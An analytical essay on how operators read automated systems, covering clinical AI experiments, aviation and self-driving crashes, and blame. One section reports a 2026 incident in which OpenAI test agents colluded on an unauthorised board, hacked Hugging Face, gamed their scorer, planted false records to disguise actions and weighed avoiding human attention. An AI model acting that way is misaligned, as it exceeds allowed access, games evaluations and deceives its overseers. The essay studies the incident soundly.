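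Professionals can also rely too little on a system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model while others used conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who lacked it. Physicians with access therefore failed to benefit from most of the help available to them, and a study designed only to detect automation bias would have missed this.

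### Explanations written by language models

Newer explanations often look more like a colleague's report than a chart of weights. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the best result so far from giving professionals such explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

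Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those who worked alone, by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), and than those who got the list, by 9.7 points.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their comparison doesn't quite isolate that effect, because the advice differed too. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it was asked to reason step by step and in 75% when it wasn't. That gap could account for a good part of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups, even if reading the reasoning had no effect. That difference was also no longer statistically significant at the conventional level once the researchers adjusted for the radiologists'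 experience and other characteristics (P = 0.081). A cleaner experiment would give every group the same diagnoses and vary only the reasoning.

Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't show that radiologists do better when they know the mechanism. In one of the cases, a 59-year-old woman had inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and more masses in her liver. The model's written reasoning was that the long blindness suggested an old melanoma of the eye that had since spread. Radiologists can check this reasoning against the scans and the history, whether or not it was what led the model to its answer. They are judging a claim about the patient, so the experiments on the faithfulness of written reasoning are no reason to stop, provided they don't also treat the text as a record of how the model works.

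A similar kind of judgment about citations had mixed results. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to decide whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer correct. When CORA was right, physicians who had been wrong switched to its answer in 77% of the decisions in which they saw support and 34% of those in which they saw none. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right gave up their answer in 15 of the 23 decisions in which they saw support and 2 of the 25 in which they saw none.

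The physicians had good reason to consider whether the citations supported CORA's answers. CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most of the physicians who rated its citations saw support, and on 66% of the others. But the physicians mostly missed wrong answers that had plausible citations, the kind of error a careful reader should catch. The study cannot show that the citations caused this, because every physician received them. Physicians who were already unsure of their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's.

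*AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also mentions a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Forming their own view first may help people notice errors, but on this evidence AI can improve a diagnosis without that step.

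The largest recent review is a little more favourable to explanations than the 2024 one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

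That could mean that explanations helped people judge the AI's answers, or that explanations persuaded them to copy an AI that was usually better than they were. Either would raise their average. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in further ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks.

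### Reliability figures

An operator who cannot judge an output herself might make better decisions if she is given a number for how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests something like this with 72 AI-trained physicians. They diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, a much higher error rate than a useful tool would have in practice.

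One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The ratings came from three language models of different families. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Among recent experiments with professionals, this trial best supports the reliability view, because the physicians improved without learning anything about how ChatGPT reached its recommendations. But it tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, and the ratings probably account for most of the improvement. The benchmark figure is the same for all six cases, so only the ratings can show a physician which three recommendations are wrong. The ratings are more like a second opinion from three other readers than a tested record. A red light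 is, in Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's terms, a defeater for that particular recommendation.

We don't know how the physicians would have done with the ratings if errors had been rare. A warning is usually worth heeding when half the recommendations are wrong, but if only one in fifty is wrong, even a fairly good warning system will produce mostly false alarms, for the same reason that most alerts in the screening clinic were false. Physicians might then learn to ignore the red light, much as the crew at Three Mile Island must have learned to ignore most of their alarms.

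### Interpretation at work

All these experiments hold other things equal, so a consistent difference between randomly assigned groups has to come from what the researchers changed. But the researchers achieve this control by removing most of what surrounds a decision at work. Participants usually decide alone, about cases that nobody will treat, with a tool they met an hour earlier. Mathur and Desai add that even longer studies tend to examine how people's opinions of an explanation change, not how the explanation itself develops as people keep using the system.

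For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed over time how radiologists used opaque AI tools in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used the tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgment without giving reasons, which made the radiologists less certain.

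Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer regularly used the tool's results in their final judgments. They had developed ways of questioning the results, such as going back to the scan to see what the tool might have picked up. Radiologists in the other departments did not do this, and the tools' results had little influence on their final decisions. The lung radiologists come close to the hermeneutic ideal, since they treated a disagreement with the tool as a question about the image and never needed to see inside the model. However, the study records how they reached their diagnoses but not whether the diagnoses were more accurate. The departments also differed in their work and their tools, so one can't tell how much of the difference in use was due to the habit of questioning.

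Organisations may also appoint someone to interpret a system for everyone else. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), by Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, reports a 31-month study of the introduction of a crime-prediction algorithm in the Dutch police. Intelligence officers were assigned to translate its predictions for police managers. At first they mostly passed the predictions on. Later they began to interpret them, and eventually they selected and replaced predictions using their own judgment.

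This case is uncomfortable for the hermeneutic view because people who never have to test their interpretation can end up replacing what they are interpreting with their own judgment. The officers could not find out why the algorithm had predicted a burglary in a particular area, so they supplied a reason from what they knew about crime. The managers had no way to check that reason and still thought they were acting on the algorithm. The officers' judgment may have been better than the algorithm's, but nobody involved could tell.

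The child-welfare hotline provides a rarer kind of evidence because the tool's errors there were accidental. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues used the software glitch in the tool's first year in Allegheny to compare the scores screeners saw with the scores it should have shown. The screeners had changed their decisions when the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the family's risk, even when overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval.

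They managed this without knowing how the tool weighed anything, which counts against the idea that operators must understand the mechanism to catch errors. It is less clear that they read the scores well. If a screener relied mostly on the teacher's report and the family's records, as she had before the tool existed, her decisions would agree more often with correct scores than with incorrect ones, even if she never suspected an error. On this interpretation, having other information and the authority to use it protected the screeners more than their understanding of the tool did. The transcripts that Wildeman studied fit this fairly well, since caseworkers there attributed disagreements to information about the family that the algorithm lacked.

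The glitch provides better evidence than an ordinary workplace study because nobody chose which families it affected. But it was not a randomised experiment, and the families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that made them easier to assess.

Researchers can sometimes also run randomised trials in workplaces. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. If physicians had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians who worked without it. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart (P = 0.81), and the two groups did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

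The trial's report calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. The result is reassuring compared with the mammogram experiment. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians had barely read the assessments, or if the assessments mostly contained what the physicians would have written anyway. One would have to look at the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong to learn whether physicians relied on it appropriately.

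### A study that could decide between the views

None of these studies compared operators who were taught to read outputs with operators who received explanations or reliability figures. The hermeneutic view therefore rests largely on field studies, which show that people interpret outputs but rarely show whether they interpret them correctly. Experiments support the other views, but most used planted errors and unfamiliar tools.

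A fairer test could take radiologists who have used the same tool for at least a year and randomly assign whole clinics to four groups, so that colleagues don't pass on what they have learned. Each group would get the same number of hours of training:

- One group would practise reading outputs, including how to form an expectation first, what to ask when the tool disagrees, and which evidence could overturn their answer.
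- One would receive explanations of individual outputs, which the researchers had tested beforehand to make sure that they described what influenced the tool.
- One would receive error rates for the kinds of patient and scanner that the clinic deals with.
- The last would have a course on some other subject and go on using the tool as before.

The study should use errors that the tool makes itself. Follow-up would reveal most of them, including those that nobody noticed at the time, but the researchers would have to wait a year or two to see which patients turn out to be ill. For each group, they would then calculate how many of the tool's errors the radiologists overruled and how many of its correct outputs they followed. The researchers should not make everyone write down a diagnosis before seeing the output. This would give more detailed results, but it would also give all four groups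 part of the reading training.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose radiologists normally overrule half of the tool's errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 65%, the researchers would need about 170 errors in each group. If the tool is wrong on 5% of scans, each group would need about 3,400 scans, and probably several times as many, because decisions by the same radiologist tend to be similar.

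If the clinics trained in reading overruled more errors without rejecting more correct outputs, the hermeneutic view would gain the support it now lacks. The same result in clinics given explanations or error rates would favour the corresponding view. A group that overruled more errors but also rejected more correct outputs would only have become more suspicious. The measurements would be worth repeating after another year, since people may stop reading explanations or error rates once they are used to them, and may also stop asking questions.

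This study would be much harder to run in the caseworker's county. A radiologist's patient usually finds out eventually whether she was ill, but when a screener closes a report, the county may never learn what was happening in that home. To find out how often the screeners and the tool were wrong, the county would have to send investigators to a random sample of the families it had decided to leave alone. Some of those visits would help a child, but many others would give parents good reason to ask why they were being investigated.

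## Accidents and incidents: what operators could read and who was blamed

After an airliner crash, investigators can spend years studying a few minutes of flight, using recordings of what the instruments registered and what the pilots said, whereas a county may never learn what happened in a home it decided to leave alone. Accidents therefore show in more detail than most experiments how people read a system under pressure, and they also show whom the public and the courts hold responsible afterwards. The questions in each case are what the system did, what the operator saw or heard, what she could have worked out in the time she had, and who was blamed.

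### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals high over the Atlantic, which blocked its Pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without a valid airspeed, so it switched off. The flight controls changed to Alternate Law, a mode in which the computers no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The captain was resting, and two less senior pilots were in the cockpit. About four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

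A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and no longer produces enough lift. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the angle should have been about 3 degrees at that stage of the flight, and a stall would begin at 10. One of the pilots pulled the nose up and kept pulling after a synthetic voice announced "STALL". The angle reached as much as 23 degrees after a minute and a quarter, and later 41. His colleague could not feel what he was doing because the two control sticks are not linked.

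The stall warning made matters worse. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the computers reject readings of the angle when the measured speed is below 60 knots, since an airliner in normal flight never goes that slowly. This one did, because it was falling with its nose up and very little air was entering the probes from the front. The warning therefore depended on the measured speed as well as on the stall:

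| What the aircraft was doing | Measured speed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flying normally | Above 60 knots | Silent |
| Stalled | Above 60 knots | Sounding |
| Deeply stalled | Below 60 knots | Silent |
| Still stalled, with the nose coming down | Above 60 knots again | Sounding |

A pilot who tested his interpretation by acting on it would have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the spoken warning stopped when he pulled back and returned when he correctly lowered the nose. By Degani and colleagues' standard, the warning was defective because it was silent in two situations that call for different actions.

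The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break before the measured speeds became too low for it to continue. The pilots could have read the situation correctly in that time. The altimeter and attitude display were working, and an aircraft that loses height with its nose up and its engines at high power is almost certainly stalled. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. The BEA thought they might have believed they were flying too fast, and on the cockpit recording, one of them says he has the impression of a crazy speed. That belief would have explained some of the noise and shaking, and made raising the nose seem sensible.

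The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, just as the warning stopped. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, a newcomer to the control room had seen what his colleagues were missing.

When the BEA published its final report in 2012, American news outlets focused on the pilots, as Elish describes, though the bureau had also criticised the pilots' training and the feedback they got from the system. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It accepted that the companies had been imprudent but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

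On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed this and convicted both companies. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports the court's reasoning. The judges thought the lower court had considered the pilots' actions separately from the chain of events that caused them. They found that Airbus had underestimated how serious speed probe failures were and had not properly informed the airlines that used the probes. Air France had not trained its pilots for this danger and had paid too little attention to repeated icing incidents. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the pilots had done all they could and that nobody could reproach them for anything.

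Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, a combined total of less than €2,000 per death. According to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*, both have appealed to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters, so the convictions are not final.

The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court did not rule out that the pilots made mistakes, and a person can make a mistake without being at fault for it. France's main pilots' union has long made a more modest claim, reported in TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*, that nobody could attribute the accident to the pilots alone. The evidence supports the union's claim more strongly than the court's, because the crew had a working alarm for most of a minute.

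### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Air France 447 pilots knew what a stall was, but the Lion Air pilots whose 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 had never heard of MCAS, the system that moved the stabiliser and pushed the nose down. That crash and a second 737 MAX crash in Ethiopia the following March killed 346 people.

Boeing meant MCAS to act when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, set out the conditions for it: a high angle of attack, the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted. When all of these held, MCAS pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and it did so again for as long as they continued to hold. On both flights a faulty sensor registered a high angle throughout. (In the revised version, MCAS acts only if two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once for each such event.)

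Boeing's designers and test pilots expected a crew to recognise a stabiliser moving by itself and follow the checklist for it. But the faulty sensor also set off many other alarms, so the pilots were already diagnosing several problems when MCAS activated. Their instruments did not show the angle of attack, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person who could see what the sensor was sending. She would notice that it had indicated a high angle since the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, and she would conclude that the sensor was broken. This is the hermeneutic circle at its most useful, since her grasp of the whole flight corrects one of its parts. It needs no knowledge of the software, but it does need the number, which the pilots did not have.

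Indonesia's investigators found that an earlier crew had handled the same fault, although they did not know about MCAS either. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, they were flying the same aircraft to Jakarta with an additional pilot in the cockpit. They noticed that the stabiliser kept moving, cut the power to its motor, and adjusted it by hand for the rest of the flight. However, their written report mentioned neither the stall warning nor the stabiliser, and the next crew took over the aircraft without that information.

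After the first crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the checklist. That information reached the Ethiopian pilots, and they cut the power to the motor, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand.

Early discussion of both crashes often criticized the airlines and their pilots. In a January 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had misled the regulator about MCAS. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged one of Boeing's pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

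### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" when the operator protects a machine by absorbing the blame for an accident, so that people still regard the technology as sound. The term describes how the public and the press perceive an accident, not legal liability.

The idea came out of research on the history of autopilots and the lawsuits about them. For decades, a US federal regulation has made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. Meanwhile, manufacturers automated more and more of the flying. In 1986 an expert told a newspaper that the new Airbus A320 would protect the people on board from "any dumb moves by the pilot". In Elish's view, pilots remained responsible even as control shifted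 to computers.

The rules for certifying autopilots had a similar effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and nobody certifies the pilot and autopilot together. If the autopilot switches off as designed and the pilot then misunderstands the situation, the autopilot has not malfunctioned under these rules, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

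The arrangement also gives the pilot the part of the job that people do badly. Research that Elish cites shows that pilots generally become less aware as automation increases and lose skills they don't use. The two less senior pilots on Air France 447 had spent most of their hours in Airbus cockpits, watching systems more than flying. When the automated system stopped working, they suddenly had to take over with little practice.

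Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technician saw an error message suggesting that the machine had not delivered the dose, and sometimes gave it again. A newspaper headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". Elish offers two explanations for why the technicians were not blamed. They had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, apart from patients who reported pain. The public also heard about the accidents only nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. After a plane crash, by contrast, people want to know the cause the same evening, when the operator is often the only cause anyone can name.

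This argument explains why early blame is unreliable better than it explains where blame ends up. A French court has now cleared the pilots of Air France 447 in the strongest terms, seventeen years after the crash. Elish also notes that automation has made flying much safer, so the argument is against judging pilots as though they still had the control they lost to automation, not for returning that control to them.

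### Two drivers

Drivers of partly automated cars test the idea, because they can usually see the danger more clearly than a pilot can. On 18 March 2018 a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. America's National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But its software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been heading. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The car did not alert the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, until 0.2 seconds before impact.

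Vasquez was looking down at her phone. The board concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. She could have seen a woman with a bicycle without interpreting the software, so her position was different from that of the Lion Air pilots. But the board criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing little about the boredom that comes from watching a car drive itself. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

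Elish records that within days the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Some of that blame is fair because she controlled where she looked, but she had no say in the decisions to disable the brakes or to send her out alone, and nobody was prosecuted for those decisions.

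In August 2025 a federal civil jury in Miami divided the fault for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A man driving a Tesla on Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone when the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver's foot was on the accelerator, which prevented Autopilot from braking. The families' lawyers argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for.

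The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The verdict allows several parties to share the blame, which seems much closer to the facts than choosing between a careless driver and a bad car. The driver had an unobstructed view of the junction and chose to look for his phone. A jury could blame him for that and still find that Tesla had made such behaviour more likely.

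In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of hypothetical crashes involving cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. This fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, since both the human and the machine usually do something wrong in a real accident.

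Peng Liu and Yong Du, by contrast, reported soon afterwards that people judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it than when a human had. The two findings can both be true, because people may blame machines severely for their own failures but excuse them when there is a careless human to blame. Participants in such studies learn exactly who did what, whereas after a real crash most people first learn who was at the wheel and may wait a year or more to read about the software.

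### Reading the messages of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had meant to keep the AI agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evidence from this incident consisted largely of written sentences.

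At first, cheating seemed the obvious motive. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher, comparing the attack to going to the teacher's house to steal the answer key. OpenAI had also said that its models were looking for secret information to cheat with.

A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) proposed a different reading, that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and only secondarily to find answers. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

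The agents' behavior is the best evidence for this. In the short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt says that within four hours they had developed a universal way of cheating, which let them produce the expected answer to any task. Cotra points out in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that they still went on working together and turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them. Agents trying only to produce the answers would have had little reason to continue.

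The agents' written reasoning shows why they spent days trying to deceive the scorer. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and fail them if they had cheated. The inference was reasonable but false, because OpenAI had not included that check in its version.

For a more systematic picture, the investigators took the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI model label the motives in their written reasoning. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so most agents had both aims. The conclusion therefore depends on which aim was the main one. The model chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. If it had wrongly chosen the scorer for about 15 of those agents, the two main motives would actually be about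 equally common.

### How the investigators read, and how sure they were

The agents wrote their messages in a dense shorthand that they had developed among themselves. An agent called itself "poisoned" if it had seen an answer it was not supposed to have. For some time the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a large project. On their third visit, with a fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name. Their method resembled Schleiermacher's, in that they learned how a group of writers used its words, traced messages to the agents that had written them, and revised their reading of the parts as they saw more of the whole.

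Some phrases remained ambiguous. One agent considered keeping a technique to itself "to avoid swarm and service patch". It may have wanted to stop other agents from using up the technique before somebody repaired the software. The investigators also considered that "service patch" might loosely mean a wider human response, in which case the agent was thinking about how to avoid people's attention.

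Wijk and colleagues caution that these findings are uncertain. They had no time to check the classification of motives carefully. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a harmful submission a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first summary had been too severe, since the other agents had approved the submission. Interpreters always bring a pre-understanding to a text, but this is a particular problem when they share it with the author.

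The written reasoning may also leave out what influenced the model. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had inserted while testing ways to disguise their actions. The false records that investigators found were all small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

It would have been more conclusive to give new agents full information about the scorer and see whether they lost interest in Hugging Face. But the investigators could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

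OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and it could remove non-public information from their text. Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to calling such a report independent. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose, but they admit that they made some editorial choices to help keep companies willing to invite investigators. They saw a great deal of evidence about the motive, so these limits matter less there than for questions they had agreed not to ask, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

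The two readings predict different conduct whether or not a program can have motives, a word that The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* puts in quotation marks when it describes what METR wants such inquiries to establish. If the agents wanted answers, better protection for the answers might have prevented the attack. If they wanted to get past the scorer, OpenAI would have done better to remove the impossible tasks, which made up an estimated 30% to 40% of the set and left agents with no honest way to pass.

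### Who accepted responsibility

The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so it is unclear what the company's staff could have understood during the attack. They could not have read everything. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Even if each had contained only 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than thirty working years to read them all. A supervisor in that position depends on software to select what she sees, and if it selects badly, she may have no sign that anything is wrong.

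After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had caused it. Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) presented this as accepting responsibility, but OpenAI could admit that its models caused the intrusion without admitting that its managers were at fault. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that talk of an agent acting on its own draws some criticism away from the company, even though people had decided to switch off specific safeguards for the test.

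Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make the same complaint about the official inquiries. By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Nguyen and colleagues warn that inquiries that focus on the models' behaviour, rather than the test environment and management's decisions, could end up producing the company's defence for it.

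This reverses Elish's idea. At Three Mile Island, people blamed the operators and went on trusting the equipment. Talk of rogue agents puts the blame on the equipment, and since nobody can fine or imprison equipment, the blame goes no further. OpenAI has not relied on that language alone. Its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes the headings "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" and "Safeguard coverage in internal evaluations", both of which concern things that people at the company had decided or overlooked.

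A finding about the agents' motives does not have to excuse anyone. The appeal court in Paris examined the pilots' actions to ask why two companies had left them so badly prepared. An inquiry could likewise use the agents' messages to ask who gave the agents impossible tasks and who was supposed to be watching them.

### Misread, unreadable or withheld

Saying that an operator misunderstood the system can describe three different situations. She may have misread signs that were good enough, as the crew of Air France 447 did while the stall warning sounded. A sign may have been unreadable because it looked or sounded the same in situations that called for different actions, as was the case with the warning once it had fallen silent. Or somebody may have withheld information she needed to interpret the signs, as Boeing did by leaving MCAS out of the manual.

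Researchers can, at least in principle, distinguish operator error, missing information and a poor display by putting other competent operators in a simulator with the same displays and the same amount of time. If most of them read the situation correctly, the original operator misread the signs. If most get it wrong, the researchers could repeat the test with a new group that is given whatever the designers knew. If that group succeeds, the missing information was to blame. If it also fails, the display needs changing, and no amount of training or disclosure can substitute for that.

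The reason an operator failed to understand a system affects who should be held responsible for the accident, though it doesn't settle the matter. An unreadable sign suggests that the designers are responsible, and withheld information suggests that whoever withheld it is. A misreading suggests that the operator is responsible, but only if someone had prepared her to read the signs, and the court in Paris found that Air France had not. One accident can involve all three problems at different moments. According to that court, Airbus had failed to inform airlines properly about the probes, so the crew of Air France 447 already lacked information when they misread the warning, which later became unreadable.

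Some failures do not fit this scheme. Vasquez was not looking at the road, so she did not read anything. A supervisor of 1,200 agents might understand every message she opened but never open the important one.

### The flights that landed

Drawing conclusions about operators from accidents is risky because accident records leave out the times when nothing went wrong. If pilots read a confusing cockpit correctly 999 times in 1,000, the investigators' files will contain only the one misreading. Someone who read only those files would think that people are very bad at interpreting machines, and probably that the machines are worse than they are.

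This objection is right that no number of crash reports can show how often operators misread a system. But one can compare a crash with flights on which the same thing went wrong and everybody survived. The BEA examined thirteen earlier cases in which airliners of the same family as Air France 447's had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude, and all of those crews had kept control. This strengthens the case that the crew of Air France 447 misread a situation that other pilots had managed. It provides much less evidence about the stall warning, which fell silent in a deep stall, because none of the other crews entered one.

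The two Lion Air flights make a closer comparison, since the same aircraft had the same fault on consecutive days and neither crew had heard of MCAS. The crew that landed safely had a third pilot in the cockpit, who may have had time to watch the stabiliser while the others flew. With only two flights to compare, luck or greater skill could also explain the different outcomes.

Successful readings are also hard to find because people seldom write them down in full. The pilots who saved the Lion Air aircraft left out of their report information that would have helped the next crew. Even when crews report an incident, an airline may take a safe landing as proof that its pilots can cope. The appeal court convicted Air France partly because the airline had paid too little attention to repeated icing incidents that had ended in safe landings.
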